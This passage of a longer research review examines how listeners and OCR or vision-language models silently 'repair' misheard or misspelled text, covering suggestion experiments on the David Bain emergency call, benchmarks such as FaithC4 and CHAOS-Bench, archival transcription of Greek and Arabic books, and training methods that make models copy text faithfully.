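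A story can make a poor suggestion more persuasive. In *Forensic Transcription* (2021), Fraser describes an earlier experiment in which the same police phrase had only a weak effect on people who knew nothing about the case, but most people accepted it after reading a story similar to the one told at the trial. In *Contextual Biases in the Interpretation of Auditory Evidence* (2010), a separate American team, Lange, Thomas and colleagues, also found that transcripts and a legal setting could bias how people interpreted recordings.

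Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, studied how people respond to two competing suggestions. They used a 1994 emergency call in which David Bain, a New Zealander, reported that he had found his family murdered. The call includes four seconds of heavy breathing. Years after Bain's conviction, a police officer preparing the recording for a retrial thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides rejected this, the court removed the four seconds, and the jury acquitted Bain.

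Fraser and Kinoshita had fifty students listen to the passage, first without a suggestion and then with each of two suggestions in turn. Nobody heard "I shot the prick" at first, but about half accepted it once it was suggested, and nearly all of those who received it as their first suggestion were confident. The other suggestion, "I can't breathe", fits the sounds better, though it may also be wrong. In the group that started with "I can't breathe", 84% accepted it, but about half the group still accepted "I shot the prick" afterwards.

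The suggestions also made people less willing to say they heard no words. At first, 19 of the 50 said so, but only 7 did after the first suggestion and 6 after the second. If the passage is just breathing, the suggestions led most of those 19 to abandon the right answer.

These experiments do not show how much of the change was in perception. Fraser and Kinoshita asked whether the caller "might have said" the phrase, and a cautious listener could agree to that without hearing it clearly. They also had no comparable recording in which someone really said it, so they could not calculate *d′*. People who wrote "Adelaide bank account" in their own transcripts made a stronger commitment, but they may still have been partly following the suggestion.

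### Setting a suggestion aside

An earlier experiment on the Bain call tested whether people could discard the phrase once they learned it was wrong. Fraser (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, reports that about 30% of one group heard "I shot the prick" after the researchers suggested it. The researchers later told the group that the experts had rejected the phrase, but about half of those who had heard it still heard it at the end.

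A second group first learned of the phrase when the researchers told them that experts had rejected it, and 14% of them heard it anyway, since telling people that a reading is wrong also tells them what to listen for. By the end, about the same share of each group heard the phrase.

In both groups, people who heard the phrase were more likely to judge the caller guilty. This does not prove the phrase changed their verdict, because people who had distrusted the caller from the start were also more likely to find him guilty.

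In *Forensic Transcription*, Fraser argues that this influence affects everyone and that people cannot control it by willpower. The claim that it affects everyone may be too strong, since many listeners never reported the suggested phrase. The claim that people cannot control it is plausible but harder to establish. About half of the people who had heard the phrase stopped reporting it after the correction, but they may have changed only their answer and not what they heard. In the experiment with two suggestions, nearly everyone who first accepted "I shot the prick" gave it up when offered "I can't breathe". But they had a new suggestion to replace it with, which is different from returning to what they heard before the first one.

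### The evidence for the five predictions

1. **Repair is likelier when the marks are less clear.** Listeners almost never detected a missing sound under a cough or other noise, but often detected it when the gap was silent. Similarly, Perea and colleagues found that word frequency had a larger effect on reading only when the handwriting was bad. The support is strong, although a cough can hide all the evidence for a sound, while a badly written letter usually leaves some.

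2. **Repair is likelier when the context allows fewer alternatives.** Only an *s* completes "legislatures", and almost everyone heard one. Samuel's comparison of real and made-up words also supports this prediction. The support is strong for context within a word. It is moderate for wider context, because predictable sentences mainly changed people's answers, though that would be enough to put a wrong word in a transcript.

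3. **Repair is likelier when the expected form is closer to the written one.** People mistake "jugde" for "judge" more readily than "jupfe", and the made-up phrase that fitted the recording worked better than the police phrase that did not. The support is moderate. Fraser compared only two phrases, in different parts of the recording, and about half of Fraser and Kinoshita's students accepted a phrase that fitted poorly.

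4. **Repair is likelier when the task asks for the whole or its meaning than when it asks for single letters.** Johnston and McClelland found that the advantage of words could disappear when people concentrated on one letter position. The support is moderate but indirect, because in that experiment the context suggested the correct letter. Attention to detail also has limits, since Warren and Obusek's listeners could not find the missing sound even when they knew that there was one.

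5. **The reader often does not notice the repair.** Nineteen of Warren's 20 listeners thought that the sentence was complete, and many people were confident about suggested phrases that were wrong. The support is strong for speech hidden by noise. It is weaker for reading, where people easily notice many misprints and may pay extra attention to bad handwriting.

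## Printed pages with planted misspellings

When a model corrects a misspelling in crisp print, poor legibility cannot explain the change. Lee and colleagues used this idea to build a test called FaithC4 from ordinary web text. They took 500 passages in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean, altered some of the words, and laid out each passage as a single page in 9-point type. The altered text is the reference, so correcting an altered word counts as an error.

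They altered words of four or more letters in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the inner letters, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Random replacement puts an unrelated letter in every position ("xkpmewqi"). Visual replacement swaps letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"). Chinese has no spaces between words, so in Chinese text they altered runs of four characters and left out scrambling.

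Each version changes about 5% of the characters. Random replacement changes every letter of a word, while scrambling and visual alteration change only a little over half. An English page of about 600 words therefore contains about 25 randomly replaced words, 44 scrambled ones or 46 visually altered ones.

The visually altered words are not always clear evidence, because some of the swaps turn *m* into *rn* or *d* into *cl*, which Lee and colleagues call indistinguishable at typical reading sizes. The scrambled words can be told apart from the originals at those sizes.

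The 15 systems were two traditional OCR programs (Tesseract and docTR), five VLMs specialised for OCR, and eight general VLMs, all small or low-cost. The general VLMs were asked to extract all the text, with no mention of mistakes.

### How much accuracy fell

On unaltered English pages, 13 of the 15 systems had a word error rate (WER) below 1.5%. Altering words raised WER by at most 0.72 percentage points for traditional OCR, by 0.10 to 3.42 points for the specialised VLMs, and by up to 6.90 points for the general ones. Gemini-3-Flash was the exception among the general VLMs, with a rise of at most 0.23 points, similar to traditional OCR.

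Lee and colleagues attribute this ordering to the strength of each system's language prior and report that the ordering holds in all three languages. But the groups overlap a good deal. The specialised model olmOCR-2 lost more accuracy than GPT-5.4-mini did. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B did no worse on altered pages than on clean ones. In Korean, random replacement hurt Tesseract more than it hurt any VLM, although Tesseract already got 40% of the words wrong on clean pages.

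Gemini-3-Flash also fits this explanation poorly, since its knowledge of English is unlikely to be weaker than that of a model with 4 billion parameters. A strong prior apparently does little harm if the model gives enough weight to the image.

### How often the models restored the original word

WER counts every kind of mistake, so Lee and colleagues sorted the errors at scrambled words into four categories. The model wrote either the original word, something close to the scrambled form, something moderately similar to it, or something unrelated. They report that Qwen3.5-4B "rewrites 27.4% of perturbed words".

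The 27.4% is a share of the errors, because the four categories add up to 100% and none of them is for correct copies. In an earlier study with a similar table, Lee and colleagues say explicitly that the table covers only words the model failed to copy.

Multiplying this share by the error rate at scrambled words, which Lee and colleagues report separately, gives the share of all scrambled words that each model restored:

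| System | Type | Rise in WER (points) | Scrambled words wrong | Errors that restore the original | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.17 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.13 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 0.61 | 1.2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2 | Specialised | 1.40 | 2.0% | 54% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.94 | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
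| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 2.29 | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 3.31 | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2 | Specialised | 3.42 | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.90 | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

Qwen3.5-4B copied 97% of the scrambled words exactly, gibberish included, and silently corrected about one every three pages. A restoration rate of 27% would have meant about 12 corrections per page, so that figure greatly overstates how often the model repairs scrambled words.

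These few cases are almost certainly repairs. Misreading one letter will hardly ever turn "sdanartd" into "standard", and none of Tesseract's roughly 150 errors on scrambled words produced the original word. Chance matters more with visually altered words. In the earlier study, about 15% of Tesseract's errors on such words also produced the original, because a program that mistakes *o* for *a* will sometimes undo the alteration by accident.

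LightOnOCR-2 had the lowest word error rate of the 15 systems on clean English pages, at 0.14%. But in more than half of its errors on scrambled words, it wrote the original word instead of the scrambled one on the page. Anyone choosing a system by its accuracy on clean pages would therefore have picked one whose mistakes are unusually hard to spot.

Lee and colleagues also ran a test whose percentages do cover all altered words. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what the highlighted word was. It restored 4.9% of scrambled words, 6.0% of visually altered words and no random ones. The 4.9% is about four times the model's rate on whole pages. One possible reason is that asking about "the highlighted word" implies there is a proper word to find.

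### Errors in words that nobody altered

Most of the rise in WER comes from errors on words that Lee and colleagues did not alter. On clean pages, Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong. On pages with scrambled words, it got 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong, about seven times as many. It got about 18 words wrong on a typical scrambled page, and 16 of them were unaltered. The model restored a scrambled word on only about every second page.

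For olmOCR-2, errors in unaltered words rose about ninefold. For Gemini-3-Flash they rose by a factor of only 1.2.

Errors may spread to unaltered words partly because a string like "sdanartd", once a VLM has written it, disrupts the model's later predictions. Lee and colleagues suspect that this spread and the repairs share a mechanism, since Gemini-3-Flash shows neither and Qwen3.5-4B shows both. However, the two effects don't always increase together. LightOnOCR-2 restored the original word in a much larger share of its errors than Qwen3-VL-4B did, but its errors in unaltered words rose less.

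Qwen3-VL-4B's typical new error was probably a word that was only partly wrong. Its similarity to the reference fell by only 1.02 points in characters while its WER rose by 3.31 points, whereas skipped lines would have lowered accuracy by about as much in characters as in words. Some of the rise may also come from scoring, because a program that aligns output with the reference can count a mistake against the neighbouring word. Even Tesseract's errors in unaltered words rose by a factor of 1.4.

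The rise in WER is a poor measure of silent repair because it mostly shows how badly odd text disrupts the reading of normal text.

### Inside one model

To find out where repairs come from, Lee and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-VL-4B during the highlighted-word test. The model's decoder has 36 layers, each of which updates lists of numbers that represent the text and image so far. They took two measurements:

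1. They compared each layer's activity just before the answer on the altered page and on the original page. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
2. They measured how much attention the model paid to the highlighted part of the image as it began its answer. Attention here is the weight that a layer gives to each part of its input.

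Up to layer 12, the altered and original pages produced almost identical activity, with a similarity above 0.999. The similarity then fell, and in the last layer it averaged 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visually altered ones and 0.32 for random ones. In some early and late layers, the model also gave a scrambled word about twice as much attention as the original.

When Lee and colleagues ranked 409 scrambled words by similarity in the last layer, nearly all the repairs fell in the top quarter:

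| Quarter of words, by similarity | Average similarity | Words restored |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.34 | 0 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0 |
| Third | 0.55 | 1 |
| Highest | 0.73 | 19 |

They give the rate for the highest quarter as 4.66%, but that is 19 divided by all 409 words. Dividing by the roughly 102 words in that quarter gives about 19%.

They conclude from this that the model relies on its prior and restores the original word when the altered word's internal representation is almost the same as the original's. Otherwise, the model copies what it sees.

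The similarity may be high because the model has already settled on the repair, rather than being the cause of the repair. Activity in the last layer, just before the answer, largely determines the answer's first token. When the model is about to write "standard" for a scrambled word, this activity will naturally resemble the activity on the original page, where the model also wrote "standard". A better test would use an earlier layer, or change the activity directly and check whether the answer changes.

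Similarity also does not explain the difference between kinds of alteration. Visual replacement moved the representation further than scrambling did, but the model restored slightly more of the visually altered words.

Lee and colleagues also infer from the extra attention that the model detects the alteration and repairs the word anyway. But the doubled attention is an average over all scrambled words, about 95% of which the model did not restore. Attention to the word was lower in the quarter with nearly all the repairs than in the other three, so the model may well have missed the alteration in the words it repaired.

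In about 4% of cases, the model answered with an unrelated word that was prominent elsewhere on the page, such as "keto" in place of "health" on a page about the keto diet. Lee and colleagues call this context leakage and attribute it to words being too badly altered to recover. However, the model made the same error on 2.8% of unaltered words, so in most of these cases it had probably failed to find the highlighted word.

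### Closeness and the number of alternatives

People repair a misprint more readily when it is close to the right form, which is the third of the five predictions. FaithC4 tests this well for machines because it alters the same word on the same page in different ways, so the rest of the sentence provides the same context each time. Qwen3-VL-4B restored some scrambled and visually altered words but no random ones. In the earlier study by Lee and colleagues, the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B restored the original in 80% of its errors on visually altered words in scientific papers, 69% of its errors on scrambled words and under 1% of its errors on random ones. Five of the six VLMs in that study showed the same order.

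Models copy far fewer of the altered words when only one letter changes. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on a small OCR model from Tencent, introduces a test called CHAOS-Bench. The test changes one character in two or three words on each page of an academic paper, always producing a nonword, and counts how many of these nonwords appear in the output. HunyuanOCR-1.5 reproduced 14% of them, and five other OCR models reproduced 3 to 6%. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) describes a later model that reproduced about 18%. Training its vision encoder to reconstruct the page image helped somewhat.

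DeepSeek-OCR-2 copied about 95% of altered words in FaithC4, regardless of the kind of alteration, and 6% in CHAOS-Bench. The closeness of the altered words plausibly explains much of this gap, and differences between the pages probably contribute too. The CHAOS-Bench score also counts every missing nonword as a failure, so it does not separate repairs from misreadings or skipped text.

Word length seems to matter for a related reason. In the highlighted-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 8 to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none with eight or more. Lee and colleagues describe a clean cutoff between seven and eight letters, but the model made only 20 repairs in total, two of them to seven-letter words. If the true rate for words with eight or more letters were 1%, there would still be about a one in four chance that the model restored none of the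 138 it received. Scrambling also moves more letters in a long word, so length and closeness change together, and a long word with one wrong letter might be easy to repair.

These results give less support to the second prediction, that repair is more likely when the context allows fewer alternatives. A scrambled "psot" could be "post", "spot" or "stop", whereas the letters of a long word usually make only one word. If the number of alternatives mattered most, the model should have repaired the long words more often. In the highlighted-word test, the model also never read a random string as the expected word, even when the sentence left little doubt about what that word was. At least for this model, context had little effect unless the letters also resembled the expected word.

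FaithC4 does not compare predictable sentences with unpredictable ones, so it cannot test the prediction directly. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, come closer by planting errors in familiar passages, where a model that knows the text can predict almost every word. They found that models tended to recite these passages instead of reading them, and relied less on the image as their output grew longer.

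### Asking for an exact copy

The cheapest remedy is to ask. Lee and colleagues told two models that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and that they should transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing. The instruction had the following effect on WER:

| Model and page | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, clean | 0.29% | 0.66% |
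| Rise with scrambled words | 2.04 points | 1.07 points |
| Rise with visually altered words | 2.05 points | 1.33 points |
| Rise with random words | 1.69 points | 1.13 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, clean | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Rise with scrambled words | 1.48 points | 1.04 points |
| Rise with visually altered words | 1.63 points | 1.10 points |
| Rise with random words | 0.74 points | 0.50 points |

The instruction cut the rise by roughly 30 to 50% but made reading of clean pages slightly worse. For Qwen3-VL-4B, total WER on scrambled pages fell by only about a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. Lee and colleagues did not count restored words separately here, so the improvement may be mainly in the unaltered words.

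They also switched on the models' thinking mode, which is meant to make a model write out its reasoning before answering. The results barely changed, but neither model produced any reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning would help.

Larger models read clean pages better, but they were not consistently more faithful. Averaged over the three kinds of alteration, word error rate (WER) in the Qwen3.5 family rose by 1.63 points for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters), 0.81 for the 2-billion model, and between 1.19 and 1.30 for the three larger ones. In the Qwen3-VL family, WER again rose least for the 2-billion model, and it rose most for the 4-billion model. In the earlier study, Qwen3-VL-235B lost less accuracy than the 4-billion version, but a larger share of its errors restored the original text.

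### Misprints that nobody planted

Real documents contain fewer and subtler mistakes. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compares nine tools for converting documents into formats for blind and other print-disabled readers. The two million words come from some 30 readings of about 70,000 words from one 317-page Canadian report. Staff checked each suspected error against the printed page.

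Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 differed from the reference text on 3.34% of the words, but nearly all of these differences were faults in the reference, which came from the text stored inside the PDF and contained strings like "COvID-19". The model made only four real changes. It corrected "theme" to "them" in "enable theme to provide" and "came" to "come" in "would came back", changed the spelling of a Mi'kmaq place name, and turned the surname Mae into Mac.

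A model can repair a misprint only where there is one, so the four changes should be compared with the number of misprints in the report, not with its 70,000 words. Marker, another of the tools, corrected at least four grammatical slips in the report in all seven of its runs. Gemini corrected two of those four on its first run. The report may contain other slips that every tool copied, so the true rate of repair could be lower. Still, it looks far higher than the 1% or so for scrambled words. These slips were also one or two letters from the right word, and grammar left few alternatives. "Theme" is a real word, so only the rest of the sentence shows that it is a mistake. This is some support for the second prediction, but it comes from only a handful of words.

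Some other changes were worse. Marker changed the occupation "denturist" to "dentist" every time. Mistral OCR changed Portapique, the community where the events in the report began, to "Portuguese" in all five runs. Equalify Reflow, which has a language model edit the text against the page image, once changed Highway 4 to Highway 2. ABBYY FineReader, a traditional OCR program, kept every misprint. Its only errors were in accented or non-English letters, and all but one disappeared when the testers switched on French.

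A strict instruction to copy character for character helped Gemini here too. It made between zero and two changes in each of five runs, though not always the same ones. In two runs it still corrected "came". Comparing repeated transcriptions would catch changes like these, but it would miss Marker's, which were identical every time.

Even within one collection, it can be hard to predict whether a model will correct a natural misspelling. On the Uruguayan documents, Gardella and colleagues found that a Qwen model corrected *avejas* (for *abejas*, "bees") but kept *permamentes* (for *permanentes*), though both are one letter off. Karamolegkou and colleagues planted errors in Ancient Greek text to study such corrections in old books.

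Product codes such as B0CNSR37BD have no expected form for a system to restore. Lee and colleagues had systems find such codes in 150 real documents and scored them from 0 to 100, with penalties for both missed and false codes. VLMs working directly from the images had a median score of 68.6, compared with 93.5 when an OCR system first transcribed the page and a language model then picked out the codes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the second group used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than most of those in the first. But systems that did badly on random strings in FaithC4 also tended to do badly on the product codes.

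### Training models to copy

Training can do much more than instructions. In September 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues retrained two small VLMs on a mix of normal pages and pages with planted one-letter errors (*Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*). Their method combines two sources of feedback.

The first is reinforcement learning. The model transcribes a page eight times, and a program scores each attempt from 0 to 1. On altered pages, the score depends partly on how many altered words the model copied exactly. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

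The second is a teacher, a copy of the same model that Wang and colleagues had trained on 200,000 copying tasks. The teacher receives the correct transcript as text, without the image. At every token the student writes, the teacher gives a probability for each possible next token, and training pulls the student towards those probabilities. This helps when all eight attempts repair the same word, because the scores then have no correct copy to reward.

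The teacher's usefulness wears off. Wang and colleagues checked its advice at altered words that the student was already copying correctly. After 100 training steps, the teacher preferred a wrong token in 9.5% of those places. After 300 steps, it did so in 42.9%. They therefore switch the teacher off for any page on which at least one attempt scores 0.95 or more. On other pages, they multiply its influence by

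weight = (e^(−κ*R*) − e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

where *R* is the average score of the eight attempts and κ sets how quickly the influence fades. With κ = 3, which matches the figures they give, the weight is 1 when *R* is 0, about 0.18 when *R* is 0.5, and about 0.02 when *R* is 0.9. A further adjustment weakens the teacher's pull wherever the student finds its suggestion very unlikely.

The share of altered words that each model kept in CHAOS-Bench rose as follows:

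| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct transcripts | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| The same, with a constant teacher | 55.5% | 41.7% |
| The same, with a fading teacher | 59.9% | 56.4% |

Most of the gain came from showing the models misspelled pages and rewarding exact copies. The fading teacher added 8 points for one model and 4 for the other, while a constant teacher made the second model worse. With the full method, Qwen3.5-2B corrected 3.4% of the planted errors in the familiar passages from Yao and colleagues, down from 14.9%. Its general score for reading documents rose from 80 to 91 out of 100.

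*LinguDistill* trained a small VLM in the opposite direction, pulling it towards its original text-only language model on all its training data. The VLM's scores on documents and OCR fell by 27%, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The results also suggest that the models could see many of the misspellings they failed to copy in CHAOS-Bench. On a separate set of 1,000 pages that Wang and colleagues made, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3.5-2B's rate of copying altered words from 7% to 98%, so the altered letters must have been legible in the image. But those pages had the same kind of one-letter errors as the training pages, and on CHAOS-Bench, which also uses academic papers, the best model still failed to copy 40% of the altered words. Handwriting differs far more from the training pages, and a pupil's wrong digit does not produce a nonword that a model could learn to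 treat as a warning.

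## Old books and manuscripts

People who edit old documents also have to decide whether to copy a mistake or correct it. Many do both, and show which reading is the original and which is the correction.

A diplomatic transcription keeps the original's spelling and layout, including its mistakes. Queen Mary University of London (2017) explains in a guide to encoding manuscripts that a digital edition can hold both this transcription and a regularised version that is easier to read. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* points out that the transcription has to be reliable because few readers will ever look at the manuscript.

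### How editors mark corrections and doubt

Digital editors often use the tags of the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a standard for marking up texts. Four situations call for different tags:

| On the page | TEI tags | What the edition records |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake that the editor keeps | *sic* | The written form, and that the editor noticed it |
| A mistake that the editor corrects | *sic* and *corr*, grouped by *choice* | The written form and the correction |
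| A word that is hard to make out | *unclear* | The best reading and, if the editor wishes, how certain it is |
| Text that nobody can read | *gap* | That something is missing, with the reason and the extent |

An editor who finds *avejas* for *abejas*, as in the Uruguayan documents, can tag the first as *sic* and the second as *corr*. Software can then display either one. The Women Writers Project's *Errors in the original* treats identifying an error and correcting it as separate steps, and the second is optional. The TEI Guidelines' *Representation of Primary Sources* also describes how to link any part of a transcription to the matching part of the page image, so readers can check it.

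A silent repair is a *corr* without its *sic*. The plain text that most transcription models produce has no place for the missing half.

### Greek and Arabic books

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five VLMs with two traditional programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on printed books. The Greek test had 90 pages from editions of the sixteenth to twentieth centuries. The Arabic test had about 3,200 single lines from 15 books of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They used versions of Kraken trained on similar books.

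They also typeset altered Greek and Arabic prose and, as in FaithC4, scored each system against the altered version. One series of pages reordered the words without changing them, and the other changed the letters without moving the spaces between words.

The table gives the median CER on the scanned books, in percent, and the median rise in CER, in percentage points, on the most heavily shuffled pages:

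| System | Greek scans | Greek, words shuffled | Greek, letters shuffled | Arabic scans | Arabic, words shuffled | Arabic, letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1 | +0.1 | +2.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Tesseract | 7.5 | 0.0 | +6.1 | 24.6 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1 | +0.2 | +12.6 | 15.4 | 0.0 | +14.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1 | +0.4 | +16.9 | 11.3 | +1.2 | +10.6 |
| olmOCR-2 | 6.4 | +0.6 | +17.1 | 10.5 | +0.8 | +11.3 |
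| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7 | +0.2 | +12.6 | 20.8 | +1.7 | +23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0 | +0.4 | +42.5 | 17.6 | +1.0 | +26.2 |

On the scans, a system's type was a poor guide to its accuracy. Kraken was the best or joint best in both languages, while Tesseract was the worst in Arabic, probably because it had been trained mainly on artificial or modern print.

Kraken and LightOnOCR-1B, a VLM, had the same median CER on the Greek pages, but Kraken transcribed 53% of the lines perfectly and LightOnOCR-1B only 27%. A proofreader would therefore have many more lines to correct in LightOnOCR-1B's transcript.

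When the VLMs misread the letters of a word, they produced a real word 27% of the time in Greek and 45% in Arabic, compared with 17% and 22% for Kraken and 21% and 34% for Tesseract. Most of the VLMs' misreadings were not in the word lists that Karamolegkou and colleagues used, so repair probably accounts for only a minority of errors on these scans.

Errors in vowel marks may be another kind of repair. Arabic books often leave out short vowels, and a reader who knows the language can supply them. Qwen3-VL-8B made about 85 errors in vowel marks per 1,000 words, compared with about 19 for Kraken. In some of its errors, Qwen3-VL-8B added or left out marks with no basis in the print.

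Shuffling the words hardly affected any system. If the VLMs had relied on the sentence to choose each word, their errors should have risen much more. This agrees with Samuel's finding that predictable sentences changed what people heard less than familiar words did, though the words on these pages were also clear enough to read without help.

In each language, shuffling the letters reduced every VLM's accuracy more than that of either traditional program, Kraken or Tesseract. The smaller losses of the traditional programs are unsurprising, since a recogniser can learn from its training text which letters tend to appear close together.

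However, these figures do not measure repair. On the most heavily shuffled pages, Karamolegkou and colleagues redistributed the letters of a whole sentence among words of the same lengths, which left no original word in place for a model to restore. A model that gets 42% more of the characters wrong on such a page is mostly failing to read the text, not repairing it. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that the losses could come from difficulty with unfamiliar letter sequences. Their milder alterations, such as swapping two neighbouring letters in 5 to 25% of the words, leave words that a model could repair. The VLMs' errors also rose faster than those of the traditional programs on these pages, but CER does not distinguish repairs from other errors.

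### Image gain

To find out where the errors came from, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much each token in a transcript depended on the image. They ran the model over its own transcript twice, once with the page image and once without, and calculated

image gain = log P(token | image, earlier text) − log P(token | earlier text)

Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.50 without it. The image gain is ln(0.60 / 0.50) ≈ 0.18, so the model would quite likely have written the word without the image. If the probability without the image is only 0.08, the gain is about 2.0, and something on the page must have suggested the word.

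They could measure this in three models. They compared tokens in which the model had written a different word with tokens in which it had the right letters but the wrong accents or a variant spelling. The median gains were as follows:

| Model | Greek, accent or variant | Greek, different word | Arabic, accent or variant | Arabic, different word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
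| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

In Greek, the image made olmOCR-2's wrong words only about 1.2 times as probable as they would have been without it, compared with about 7 times for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models' errors look alike in a transcript, but olmOCR-2 was largely writing words that were already probable without the image, while Qwen3-VL-8B was probably confusing words that look similar. When Karamolegkou and colleagues compared errors within the same page, the difference between the models was smaller but still statistically significant.

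A low gain from the image cannot identify a repair on its own, because a token that is already probable without the image cannot gain much from it, and most correct tokens are easy to predict. In Greek, the median gain for correct tokens was 0.68 in olmOCR-2 and 0.45 in Qwen3-VL-8B, lower than for most kinds of error. The measure also depends on removing the whole image. A sharper test would blank out or alter only the word in question and leave the rest of the page in place.

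The models sometimes wrote Latin letters in place of Greek or Arabic ones, and the gains for these errors suggest that the measure does capture something real. The gains were very high in Greek (4.1 to 5.7), as one would expect when several Greek capitals look exactly like Latin ones, and much lower in Arabic (0.2 to 1.4), whose letters don't resemble Latin ones in this way.

### Remedies that helped one script and harmed the other

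If a model pays too little attention to the image, a program can try to correct this while the model is writing. One method, called M3ID, runs the model with and without the image at every step and chooses the token with the highest score, where

score = log P(token | image, earlier text) + *w* × image gain

The weight *w* starts near 0 and reached its maximum of 0.5 after about 20 tokens in these tests. To see what this does, take a model that has written the *a* of *avejas* and, for simplicity, writes one letter at a time. With the image, it gives *b* a probability of 0.6 and *v* 0.4, so it would normally write *abejas*. Without the image, it gives *b* 0.9 and *v* 0.05. At full weight, the scores are

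*b*: ln 0.6 + 0.5 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ −0.71

*v*: ln 0.4 + 0.5 × ln(0.4 / 0.05) ≈ 0.12

The model now copies the *v*. But the same formula can promote a bad guess just because that guess would be even less likely without the image.

A related method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), compares the clear image with a very noisy version of it. A third remedy leaves the transcription alone and has Qwen3-VL-8B correct it afterwards without seeing the page. The changes in median CER for the two Qwen models, in percentage points, were:

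| Remedy | Greek, 2B | Greek, 8B | Arabic, 2B | Arabic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID | −1.1 | −1.7 | +7.8 | +2.9 |
| VCD | +0.3 | +0.1 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Correction afterwards | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 |

M3ID helped in Greek but made results worse in Arabic, while VCD helped in Arabic and made no clear difference in Greek. Script may not fully explain these differences, because the Greek tests used full pages and the Arabic tests used single lines. On a full page, the model has much more preceding text to predict from when the image is missing, which changes what M3ID subtracts.

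Correcting the transcripts afterwards significantly improved the results of four of the seven systems in Greek, by at most 0.9 points, and worsened those of six of the seven in Arabic. The results worsened most for Kraken, the most accurate system in Arabic, whose median character error rate rose from about 3% to nearly 8%. An accurate transcript has few errors to fix, and a corrector working without the page image can change correct text into errors.

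Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried blocking every token that contained characters from the wrong script. In Greek, this raised error rates by 12 to 75 points. In Arabic, it changed the error rates of four of the VLMs by less than 0.2 points but raised DeepSeek-OCR's by 79. Errors rose so much in Greek partly because models have few tokens for Ancient Greek. Qwen3-VL-2B had only 769 tokens left after the blocking, compared with 4,197 in Arabic. This doesn't explain DeepSeek-OCR's result in Arabic, where it kept about as large a share of its tokens as the other models.

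These results all measure changes in CER on ordinary pages. A remedy could lower CER while making repairs more common. Correction without the image may well do this, because it can only replace unlikely text with likelier text.

### Spelling in the Uruguayan documents

The Qwen model corrected *avejas* but kept *permamentes* in the Uruguayan documents, although it had been instructed to preserve the spelling. Its median CER was the lowest of any system, but its mean CER was 11.17%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

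Gardella and colleagues noticed that another VLM, Surya, corrected fewer Spanish misspellings than the others but often produced an English word where the print was unclear. They suggest that Surya has a stronger prior for English than for Spanish. If so, it might not preserve misspellings as well in an English archive.

Some VLMs also added names to lists that were perfectly legible. HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 made up plausible passages when they could no longer follow an article in a 1940s Chinese newspaper. These additions are not repairs, because they replace no written text, but they are just as hard to notice without the page.

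### Drafts that mislead

Another way to keep a VLM's transcription close to what is written is to give the model a draft from a traditional OCR program. Farazi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?*, tested this on 1,334 lines of Arabic handwriting, mostly in Naskh, a common style of script. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the image and a draft from Tesseract, told it the draft was noisy, and asked it to correct the draft against the image. To see how much the model relied on each, they withheld the image in one test and supplied the draft of a different line in another.

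| What the VLM received | CER |
|---|---|
| Image only | 70.4% |
| Image and the right draft | 60.6% |
| The right draft without the image | 73.9% |
| Image and the draft of another line | 81.6% |

The wrong draft made the result about 11 points worse than no draft. Although the model had the right image, the draft changed what it read, much as a suggested transcript can change what people hear in an indistinct recording.

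Error rates this high mean the model could barely read the handwriting. An ideal reader in that position would also rely on a draft, but it would check whether the draft fitted the line at all. The test therefore supports the first of the five predictions, that expectation matters more when the marks are less clear. It does not show that a wrong draft would override clear writing.

Even the right draft made 44% of the lines worse and only 36% better. The overall CER still fell because the improvements were mainly in longer lines.

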